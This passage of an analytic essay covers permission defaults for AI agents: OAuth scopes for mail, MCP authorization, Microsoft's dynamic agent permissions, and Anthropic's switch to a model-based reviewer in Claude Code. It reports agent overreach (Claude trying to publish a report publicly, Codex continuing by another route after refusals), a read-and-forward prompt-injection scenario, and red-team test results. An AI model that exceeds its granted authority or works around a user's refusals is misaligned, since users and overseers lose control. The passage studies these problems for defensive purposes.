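But power only partly explains the outcome. Google had similar control over Android's identifier and left it available by default, just as it later kept third-party cookies in Chrome. The obvious difference is that Google depends on advertising. It also mattered that apps relied on the identifier for revenue rather than to function. If removing it had stopped popular apps from working, iPhone owners would have blamed Apple, and some of the harm would have fallen on the company. Publishers' loss of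 about a fifth of their advertising revenue did not have that effect.

The same control would let Apple undo the change. In October 2025, while the European cases were still open, Apple warned that regulators might force it to withdraw the feature there, according to Tsai's *Europe vs. App Tracking Transparency*. Another software update could then have removed the protection from iPhones in Europe without users changing a setting.

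## OAuth scopes and the access that agents inherit

Apple decides what an iPhone gives to an app, but most people's mail, calendars and shared files are on other companies' servers, which software usually reaches through OAuth. An AI agent that connects to a mailbox generally receives the same kind of grant that a calendar app received ten years earlier, so its default access depends on choices mail providers made before such agents existed.

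### From request to revocation

Apps that wanted someone's mail or photos used to ask for the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the faults of that arrangement. The app had to store the password and could reach everything it opened. The user could not limit how long the access lasted, and could shut out one app only by changing the password, which shut out all the others. OAuth gives each app a credential of its own. For an agent that forwards invoices, the process runs as follows:

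1. The agent's maker registers with the mail provider and receives an identifier.
2. The agent sends the user's browser to the provider with that identifier and a list of the scopes it wants.
3. The provider signs the user in and asks on a consent screen whether to allow the request.
4. If the user agrees, the provider sends the browser back with a code, which should expire within ten minutes. The agent exchanges the code for an access token.
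5. The agent attaches the token to each request for mail. The provider checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the request.
6. When the token expires, the agent presents a second credential, called a refresh token, and receives a new access token without involving the user.

The access token in the OAuth standard's example lasts an hour. But the standard sets no lifetime for refresh tokens, which apps use to get new access tokens, so an agent can keep renewing its access for years after the user saw the consent screen. Renewal can't add permissions beyond those originally granted. Providers don't have to issue refresh tokens, so lasting access is their choice as well as the app's.

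The 2012 standard barely covers revocation. A separate standard from 2013 lets an app notify the provider when it no longer needs a token, and users can usually disconnect an app in their account settings. The invoice agent could give up its access as soon as it had sent the message. Neither standard requires it to, and if the user does nothing, the agent stays connected.

### Who decides what a scope means

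A scope is a short piece of text, such as "gmail.readonly", and an app can request several at once. The standard specifies which characters a scope may contain and how to separate one from the next, but leaves the meaning to each service: "The strings are defined by the authorization server."

OAuth had to work for photo albums, bank accounts and services that did not yet exist, so one list of scopes could hardly have covered them all. But the standard does little to keep grants narrow. Apps "SHOULD" request the minimum they need, which in internet standards is a recommendation that allows exceptions. A service may grant less than the app requested if it tells the app, so an all-or-nothing consent screen is the service's choice and not a requirement of OAuth.

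Under the OAuth standard, if an app requests access without naming a scope, the service must either refuse the request or apply its own default scope.

Suppose the user wants the agent to draft the message to the accountant but not send it. Google and Microsoft both require the user to grant more access than this task needs. Gmail's scope for managing drafts also permits sending, so Google offers no way to grant drafting alone. Microsoft has a separate scope for sending, but its scope for creating drafts also lets the agent read, change and delete all the user's mail.

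### Facebook and the friends who never saw a consent screen

Facebook's early scopes let one person grant access to other people's data. From 2010, an app could ask users for permission to collect their friends' likes, birthdays and other profile details. The friends saw no request. A separate privacy setting let them limit what such apps received, but it allowed the sharing by default.

In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would remove these permissions. New apps lost them immediately, while existing apps had a year to adapt. By then the researcher Aleksandr Kogan had built a personality quiz that used them. About 270,000 people installed it, and Kogan's company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. After newspapers exposed the transfer in March 2018, Facebook estimated that it might have involved up to 87 million people, or more than 300 for each person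 who installed the quiz.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with Facebook in July 2019 that included a $5 billion penalty. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy order, partly by misleading users about how much they could control the data that friends' apps received. It also alleged that Facebook had let some developers keep collecting friends' data until June 2018, and that it had often enforced its rules according to whether it benefited financially from a developer. The new order required Facebook to cut off developers who failed to justify their need for specific data. OAuth recommends that apps request only the access they need, and the order in effect required Facebook to enforce this among its developers.

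Facebook had removed the default before the scandal, without being ordered to. Many apps depended on friends' data, but Facebook controlled the scopes and could withdraw them with a year's notice, much as Apple later withdrew its advertising identifier. The exceptions are more troubling, because a service can announce a narrower rule and keep the old one for selected partners, and users can't easily find out.

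An agent with access to a mailbox raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. When a user grants it a scope that covers all mail, the agent can also read messages from people who never consented to that access.

### Google raises the price of reading mail

Google took a different approach to Gmail. In July 2018 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees of some outside developers had read users' messages while building their products. That October Google announced restrictions on which apps could have the broadest access to consumer mailboxes:

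- Only certain kinds of app qualified, such as mail programs, backup services and tools that made people more productive with email.
- Developers could not use the data for targeted advertising, and their staff could read messages only in limited circumstances.
- Google had to review each app, and many also needed a security assessment by an outside firm.

These rules applied to what Google called restricted scopes. Developers had to pay for the assessment, which Google estimated would cost between $15,000 and $75,000 or more. Apps that had not applied for review by mid-February 2019 would lose their access over the following weeks.

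The cost fell most heavily on small developers. A $15,000 assessment comes to $15 per user for an app with 1,000 users and 1.5 cents per user for one with a million. Some users also lost features. IFTTT, which lets people link one online service to another, dropped the functions that reacted to incoming Gmail messages and kept those that only sent mail. Google's own mail features did not have to pass the review, which was designed for outsiders. As Apple had with its tracking prompt, Google imposed a privacy rule on businesses that competed with some of its own products.

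The assessment probably improved security, because many of these developers stored copies of users' mail on their servers. Google also reduced over-granting by admitting fewer apps, but the scopes stayed as broad as before. An app that passed the review could still read every message in the mailbox, and the user could not limit it to one sender.

The episode shows that a mail provider can change the terms for thousands of developers in a few months. It also created a new cost that favours the existing scopes, because a company that has paid for permission to read whole mailboxes has little reason to rebuild its product around a narrower scope unless doing so would spare it the next assessment.

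### The scopes available for one invoice

Google's documentation for Gmail lists more than a dozen scopes. These are the ones most relevant to finding the plumber's invoice and forwarding it to the accountant.

| Gmail scope | What it permits | What it can do for the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See the headers and labels of all messages, but not their text or attachments | Cannot open the invoice |
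| gmail.readonly | Search and read all messages and attachments | Finds the invoice but cannot send it |
| gmail.send | Send mail to anyone, without reading any | Sends the invoice once the agent has it |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail to anyone | Sends the invoice, with control of drafts as well |
| gmail.modify | Read, send, relabel and move mail to the trash | Does the whole task |
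| mail.google.com | Everything, including permanent deletion | Does the whole task |

The narrowest combination that works is gmail.readonly with gmail.send. Unlike the scopes in the last two rows, it doesn't let the agent delete anything. But the agent can still read every message and send email to anyone, even after the task is over.

A prompt injection attack needs the same two scopes as the task, read and send. The provider will let the agent find private messages and forward them to a stranger, because the token covers both steps. If the agent had only one of the scopes, the attack would fail because it could not both read the messages and send them out through the mailbox.

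Google offers narrower scopes for Gmail add-ons, which run next to an open message. One of them lets an add-on read only the open message, and only when the user interacts with the add-on. This scope would suit the invoice task well if the user found the message first. Having the agent search for it is more convenient but requires wider access, which accounts for some of the gap in the table.

A provider could still narrow what the agent can search. If 12 of the 20,000 messages in a mailbox came from the plumber, a scope limited to that sender would expose only those 12 and still let the agent find the right one. The agent would have access to just 11 messages it didn't need, and the user could understand the limit without technical knowledge.

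### A format for narrower grants

OAuth already has a format that could express detailed permissions. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) lets an app describe the access it wants in a structured list instead of choosing from fixed scopes. Its main example is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The bank shows the user those details, and the token then covers that payment. Another grants read access to a folder and permission to change only one file inside it.

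A mail provider could define a similar type for messages. With invented field names, the invoice request might be:

```
[
  { "type": "mail",
    "actions": ["search", "read"],
    "sender": "office@plumber.example" },
  { "type": "mail",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipient": "books@accountant.example" }
]
```

The request has two parts because an app that lists several actions and several kinds of data in one part is asking for every combination. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, an app that lists "read" and "write" with "contacts" and "photos" requests four rights. If it only needs to read the contacts and change the photos, it has to list them in two separate parts, which request two rights. A developer in a hurry can still request more access than the app needs in the finer format by combining everything in one part.

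Each service defines what the new format means, as it does with scopes. The standard suggests some common fields but does not define a mail type, and a service must reject any type it does not recognise. An app built for one provider's version would therefore fail at another's. There is also no general way to tell whether one detailed request covers more access than another, so each service has to write its own rules for comparing them.

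Developers also have trouble finding out what a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from an author at an Austrian bank, points out that the 2023 standard gives apps no way to look this up automatically, so developers have to get the details from documentation or by arrangement. The draft proposes a directory that apps can read and an error message that states which permission is missing. It also warns that a long list of permissions can make a token too large for the part of a web request that carries it.

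These gaps matter less in banking, where a payment has an obvious amount and recipient and a limited number of banks can agree on how to describe it. A general-purpose agent may need to use hundreds of unrelated services. Each service would have to define its types, check them on every request and explain them to users, and would gain little until agents asked for them. Agent makers have little reason to ask while the services offer only scopes. Arthur's model describes this situation, in which an option that would be worth more if widely adopted never attracts its first users.

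The new format has one advantage over the cookie standard's failed Set-Cookie2 header. An app can send scopes and detailed permissions in the same request, so a service can introduce the new format gradually without breaking older apps. A large mail provider could adopt it before other providers do, which would give the agents that use its service a reason to adopt it too.

### How the Model Context Protocol chooses scopes

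Many agents now reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent tools, such as "search mail" or "send message". The protocol bases authorization on OAuth for servers reached over the internet, but servers do not have to use it.

The November 2025 version of the specification sets out how the agent's software should choose its scopes. The software first tries to connect without a token. If the server's refusal specifies the required scopes, the software requests those. If it doesn't, the software requests every scope in the server's published list. If there is no list, the software leaves the scope out of its request, and the service's default applies, as in the 2012 standard.

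When the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server can reply with the extra scopes required, and the software can ask the user to approve a wider grant. An agent can therefore start with little access and gain more as its tasks require it. The specification recommends this pattern, and the published list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic use requires. But if a server's developer lists every scope, users are spared a second request, and the rule for choosing scopes sends the whole list to the consent screen. No matching process narrows the grant again when the task ends.

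MCP often involves two grants, one that lets the agent use a server and another that lets the server use a service such as Gmail. A mail tool's server may hold its own token from Google, and the MCP specification forbids it from passing the agent's token along instead. The server can protect the user by offering the agent less access than it holds. For example, it might hold gmail.readonly and gmail.send but offer only one tool, which forwards invoices to a saved address. It might also hold full access and offer a tool for everything. In both cases, Google's consent screen would describe the server's access but not how much of it the agent could use.

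Some agents don't use scopes. An agent that operates a browser in which the user has signed in to Gmail can do whatever the user can do there, and the mail provider may be unable to tell the agent from the user. This brings back much of what Hardt criticised about sharing passwords, since the provider cannot limit the agent to part of the account or disconnect it without disconnecting the user too. The ChatGPT agent mode that Michael and Roesner examined reached Gmail this way. Stricter scopes could push more agent makers towards the browser.

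### Finding the smallest sufficient grant

Where scopes do apply, software can at least choose the narrowest set. MiniScope, one of the 21 research systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, uses integer linear programming, an optimization method, to find the smallest set of privileges that an agent's task requires. It then enforces that limit with ordinary code, without using a model to judge each action.

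The invoice shows what kind of problem this is. Let x be 1 for each scope the agent requests and 0 for each it doesn't, and give each scope a weight w for how much harm it could do. The aim is to

- minimise the sum of w × x over all the scopes,
- while making sure that at least one requested scope covers each operation the task needs.

The operations here are searching, reading and sending. Suppose, for illustration only, that gmail.readonly has a weight of 3, gmail.send 2, gmail.modify 8 and full access 10.

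| Scopes requested | Covers all three operations | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | No | 3 |
| gmail.readonly and gmail.send | Yes | 5 |
| gmail.modify | Yes | 8 |
| mail.google.com | Yes | 10 |

The best answer is the pair, with a weight of 5. If every scope had the same weight, gmail.modify and full access would tie for the best answer, because each covers the task with one scope instead of two. Either would let the agent put mail in the trash, and full access would also let it delete mail permanently. A good answer therefore depends on someone choosing sensible weights. The solver can also choose only from the scopes a provider has created, so it can't remove excess access that is built into all the suitable options.

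In its developers' tests on tasks modelled on ten popular applications, MiniScope added between 1 and 6 percent to the time an agent took. If that holds outside the laboratory, speed is a poor excuse for requesting more access than a task needs. The survey identifies other limits. MiniScope depends on the tool suppliers being trustworthy, and users can change its permissions only between sessions.

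Commercial products are further from this standard. Michael and Roesner cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found coarse permissions, missing or deceptive ways to revoke them, and a gap between what users approved in the conversation and the access that took effect in the system. OAuth makes such a gap easy to create. A user may set an agent to ask before it sends anything even though its token already permits sending, so only the agent's own software enforces the restriction.

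### Microsoft's attempt to tie access to the task

Microsoft has begun to offer businesses a way to narrow an agent's access while it works. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced the controls on 19 October and presented them as a way to contain the risk from agents and adapt protection continuously. They have three parts, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes:

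- Dynamic Permissions gives an agent authority for a particular assignment and only for as long as it takes.
- Dynamic Agent Risk continually assesses what the agent is doing, using signals from devices, networks and data.
- Dynamic Conditional Access uses that assessment to reduce the agent's access or require a person's approval.

An agent that had read something suspicious could lose the ability to change company data but still read it, and so continue part of its work. At the highest levels of risk, the company could isolate or stop the agent. The agent could never receive authority that the employee it works for lacks.

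That last limit gives little protection in the invoice case, because employees can already read all their own mail and write to anyone. Protection has to come from tying access to the task. According to *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026), Microsoft intends an agent to start with no authority or the minimum, and to receive more only for an approved task. This would reverse the usual OAuth default, under which access continues until someone withdraws it. Permissions can also shrink or disappear when the task changes, as well as when it ends, according to *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026).

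The November preview was much more modest. Bradley, who tried it on 17 November, found that it detected and corrected excessive permissions in supported business applications. Administrators could also write rules to stop one agent from holding two conflicting roles, such as creating invoices and approving payments. But the preview lacked support for many types of resource, and some apps returned only "Unable to check". Bradley expected almost nobody to adopt it in that state. Microsoft seemed likely to restrict the feature to holders of particular licences, but Bradley doubted that enough customers wanted it to justify doing so.

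The preview also has an unhelpful default. It is off for existing groups of resources, so a company's agents keep their current access unless an administrator turns it on. Microsoft's advice to developers is stricter. In a guide published in October, Microsoft (2026) wrote that an agent needs only "the smallest permission set required for the current task". If the company started new agents with only those permissions, the default effect would support its advice.

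### Whether agents should reuse OAuth at all

There are practical reasons to build on OAuth. Services already check its tokens, users can disconnect one app without affecting others, and many agents would otherwise use a password or an open browser session. A new system designed for agents would need support from every mail provider, bank and calendar before it was useful, and such schemes tend not to be widely adopted, as happened with Set-Cookie2. OAuth also permits nearly everything a cautious design would need. Tokens can expire quickly, services can grant less than an app requests, and the 2023 format can describe a single payment or message.

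The argument against letting agents inherit OAuth scopes is that the scopes were designed for software that behaved more predictably. A backup app reads all of a user's mail to copy it, and its code does the same thing every night. Giving an agent the same scope is riskier because the agent acts on whatever it is asked to do and, if an attack succeeds, on whatever a stranger has written in a message. The consent screen also comes too early. The user connects the mailbox before knowing what tasks will follow, so the agent's maker has to request enough access for all of them, and a person who only forwards invoices grants as much as one who lets the agent run the whole inbox.

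Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of OAuth. The objections are to the scopes services have defined and how long grants last, and providers could change both without replacing the protocol. Standards bodies have begun work on identity and authorization for agents, but a better format will not help if mail providers don't use it.

Broad mail access does not yet meet the strict test for lock-in. Narrow grants work for payments, but nobody has shown that an agent limited to particular senders and recipients would serve people well across a whole mailbox. Technical dependence is clearly growing, since each new agent and MCP server that expects gmail.readonly would need changes if Google divided that scope. But Facebook withdrew a popular set of permissions with a year's notice, and Google made developers pay to keep their permissions. A large mail provider could therefore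 offer narrower scopes now and later require agents to use them, and the agents' makers would bear most of the cost.

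## Approval prompts in AI agents and the move to automated review

A token that lets an agent send email lets it do so at any time, so the agent's settings determine whether the user sees a message before it goes out. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked users for approval before acting. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for many users so that a second model, rather than the user, judges the agent's actions. Anthropic published figures on how people used the old default and how well the new one worked.

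### One default, changed within five months

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement for automated review, calls the original default "purposefully conservative" because the agent asked before every file edit and command. Users couldn't start a large task and leave it to run unattended. Those who wanted fewer interruptions could use a setting with "dangerously" in its name to turn off all the prompts, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that takes work to configure.

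Anthropic calls its automated review auto mode, and introduced it in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happens if the user chooses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| March | Auto mode becomes an option, first on the Team plan | Claude Code still asks |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans | A model reviews actions |
| Late October | Anthropic extends the default to most Claude apps on the same plans | A model reviews actions in those apps too |

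Hall (2026) confirmed the August change in *PSA*, written for the news site 9to5Mac on the day the change took effect. People who had already set a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and a default set by a Team administrator stayed in place. Anyone could use a keyboard shortcut to go back to approving actions.

The date the change reached large organisations is less clear. In August, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, and planned to switch them within about a month. On 22 October it still promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, reported on 23 November that auto mode was now the default on every plan. By early December, Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* described auto mode as the built-in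 starting mode for recent versions in the terminal and VS Code. The Enterprise switch has probably happened, but a personal blog is weak evidence for it, and administrators can override the built-in setting.

In outline, auto mode works like this:

1. Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without any review, because the programmer can inspect and undo the edits later.
2. For most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, a second model compares the action with what the user asked for. It also applies rules against destroying data, sending it outside and similar harms.
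3. If the reviewer allows the action, it goes ahead. If not, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this and asked the employee what to do.

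### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic's main argument was that people had stopped reading the prompts. Its March engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), put the approval rate at 93 percent. By August the rate was 97 percent.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands in a programming session are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could reflect better models or a different mix of users, as well as growing habit. Anthropic also compared the prompts with plans that Claude presented for a task. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans, so they were willing to refuse when the question interested them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, even if they see no danger in it.

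Users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62 percent had at some point turned prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

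Asking for permission was therefore a slippery default in Willis's sense. Every prompt interrupted users' work, so they had their own reason to leave the default. Unlike the banks that pushed customers out of the overdraft default, Anthropic didn't need to campaign against it, though it did provide the button that told the agent not to ask again.

A usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026 shows the same shift over a longer period. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

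Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. The rise in interruptions fits this, but it doesn't show that people interrupted at the right moments. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with the agent from the start. The study, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, attributes the trend to gradually growing trust. It adds that some of the change may just be users setting the product up as they like it, because Claude Code asked for approval by default.

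### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research firm, to take part in a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

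The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and the reviewer stopped 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the comparison can be worked out from these figures.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the model reviewer had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the model alone, so human review of this quality adds almost nothing.

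The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although it could also arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing them fewer of the same prompts would have helped only a little.

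The test probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no project or customers to protect, and they may have assumed that a study would not let them do any damage. The test also counts only commands that were wrongly allowed, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. According to the March article, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. Together, the two results are good evidence that the reviewer is better than a person who clicks through prompts.

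### Careful users and typical users

The reviewer did worse on actions Claude had attempted in real work. In March Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions from employees' sessions, all of which went beyond what the employee had authorised. The reviewer let 17 percent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

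These cases can't show whether a person would have done better or worse. Some were included because an employee refused the action, so people had already caught those.

The miss rate also reflects a decision about how much interruption to accept. The reviewer makes a quick first check, then a slower check of anything the first would block. In the March tests, the first check alone missed 6.6 percent of the 52 actions but would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Users can add their own rules, but Anthropic chose this balance for everyone. In Michael and Roesner's terms, that choice is a product-level permission, although it replaces a decision that each user used to make.

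In March, Anthropic said auto mode was a large improvement for people who ran Claude Code with the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who approved every action carefully. In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts, and by that standard it matched or beat manual approval on every measure Anthropic tested.

Both statements can be true, and the default now applies to careless and careful users alike. It protects careless users who never open the settings better than before, but it may protect careful users less well. The 1,053-person test suggests that there are many more careless users. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but to do so they must now change the default setting or remember to check.

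### Evidence from flagged sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. In 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

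This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different tasks or safer working environments. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

Anthropic hired outside firms to test the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 percent to 7 percent in a second test. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from fixing known cases. Anthropic warns that the 7 percent figure does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

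Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's competing agent.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, prompts off and no reviewer | 0.09% |
| Codex, automated review | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access and no reviewer | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as a result for auto mode, but Claude resisted nearly all the attacks without it, so the reviewer had almost no attacks left to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence of what automated review can do, because review there cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. They come from a July 2026 version that OpenAI has since updated, and the test left out the safeguards that both companies build into their browser tools.

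Anthropic designed, commissioned or published all of these tests, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. This doesn't make the results wrong, and publishing failures such as the 17 percent miss rate makes Anthropic's account more credible. But outside evidence is still scarce. Yan's study of permission rules cites one independent stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. This agrees with Anthropic's findings in its own 52 cases.

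### Other companies' defaults

When Michael and Roesner examined Codex in May and June 2026, it still asked the user for approval by default. Automated review was a separate setting that users could turn on or off at any time. When on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a programmer could not use automated review for file edits while personally approving anything that used the network.

An optional, clearly labelled reviewer lets users know who decides. Michael and Roesner preferred this to the hidden approvals they had found under the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting. They reproduced that behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

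They also complain more broadly that companies offer only two extremes, constant prompts or a model whose decisions users can barely see or control. The 21 research systems they surveyed suggest other possibilities. Twelve keep the user's effort low, for instance by accepting rules in plain language. Eleven define permissions formally, and twelve enforce them with ordinary code or by asking the user, without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieves all three, and only six clearly let users change a permission later, which most of the commercial products allow. Anthropic therefore had no finished alternative to adopt in place of auto mode.

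### Letting users write the rules

An alternative is to let people set rules in advance, which seems to offer both control and convenience. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the person had assigned. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

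One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person to decide. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked about everything | Model decided when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
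| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who approved every action and 14.5 points lower than in the group with a model. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

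Most of the rules only postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 and then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest case, because no task required the agent to read any. A "never" rule would have blocked all of this overreach without hindering any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The agent read private messages for 19 of the 35, compared with 12 of the 34 people who approved actions one at a time.

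Yan can't explain why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already dealt with the risk, but nobody tested that. The categories were also broad, so a single rule covered both a requested airport ride and an unrequested lounge pass. Participants had nothing real at stake, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, outside the original random assignment. The result is a reason to doubt that rules written by users are safer, but we can infer little from it about narrower rules, such as a limit on who can receive a message.

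Yan's second group also helps to explain Anthropic's results. In this test, the model flagged all seven overreach actions for human approval, along with three actions that the tasks required. The protection failed at the next step, when people approved 46 percent of the overreach. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, as auto mode usually does, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions but also the three useful ones.

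But people who had to review every action in Yan's study blocked about 60 percent of overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language that named the data, recipient or amount, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, in a form that takes skill to read. People may therefore review much more reliably than Anthropic's testers did if the agent asks rarely and clearly. Evidence from phone prompts, which appear less than once a day on average, also supports this.

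### What people expect an agent to do for them

An automated reviewer could also try to predict each user's decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that agents use too much data for people to judge each piece, so a model should learn users' preferences. They asked about 200 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by choosing whether it could share particular data, always or just once. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need.

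Answers depended heavily on the subject. People told the assistant to always share their data in 56 percent of decisions about entertainment but only 22 percent of those about finance. A single default for all tasks would therefore suit few people. Individual choices were fairly consistent within a subject, and a model trained on those choices predicted people's decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 66.9 percent without a record of the person's earlier choices.

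A model that accurately predicts people's data-sharing choices will also repeat their mistakes. Ninety-seven percent of the participants shared something the task didn't need, and over-sharing was much more common than withholding necessary data. When participants believed that unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. Auto mode instead judges whether the user authorised an action, but the 52 real cases show that this can be hard to tell.

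Many people who use agents at work say they don't read permission requests carefully, which is another reason for caution. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, most of whom answered detailed questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said that after seeing similar requests for a while, "I stopped caring".

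Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that companies should not treat it as a lasting preference. This weakens one justification for prompting users less often. If a 97 percent approval rate means that people aren't deciding, it isn't evidence that they want the agent to act alone.

The practitioners had firm views on access, though. Ninety-eight percent were more comfortable granting read access than other kinds, and 82 percent were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. But 62 percent would never give an agent sensitive data, and 59 percent would never give it access to email or other personal information. Most would therefore refuse, at least in principle, to grant the Gmail scopes that an invoice agent needs. They volunteered for the survey and reported their own views, so they may be less strict in practice.

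Fifty-eight percent wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 56 percent wanted finer controls over what it could reach, neither of which requires more prompts. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. One interviewee had repeatedly refused requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route was consistent with the refusals. In auto mode, Claude is supposed to look for a safer method after a block, which raises a similar question because the user may have objected to the goal as well as the method.

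### Easy to change, but so far in one direction

Anthropic first offered auto mode in March and made it the default in August. Outside developers did not have to rewrite anything, and users did not have to find a setting. Google needed years to move Android apps to new prompts because the apps depended on the old model, but no apps depended on the approval prompt in this way. The old default therefore never met the strict test for lock-in, which shows that the first permission setting for agents need not last.

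But many users had already abandoned that default. Anthropic moved it towards what they were doing, which is the easiest kind of change to make. Moving it back would better test whether early defaults are hard to change, but Anthropic has had no reason to try. Each of its changes reduced the number of approval prompts. It recommended auto mode for isolated environments in March, made the mode standard for programmers in August, and extended it to other apps in October.

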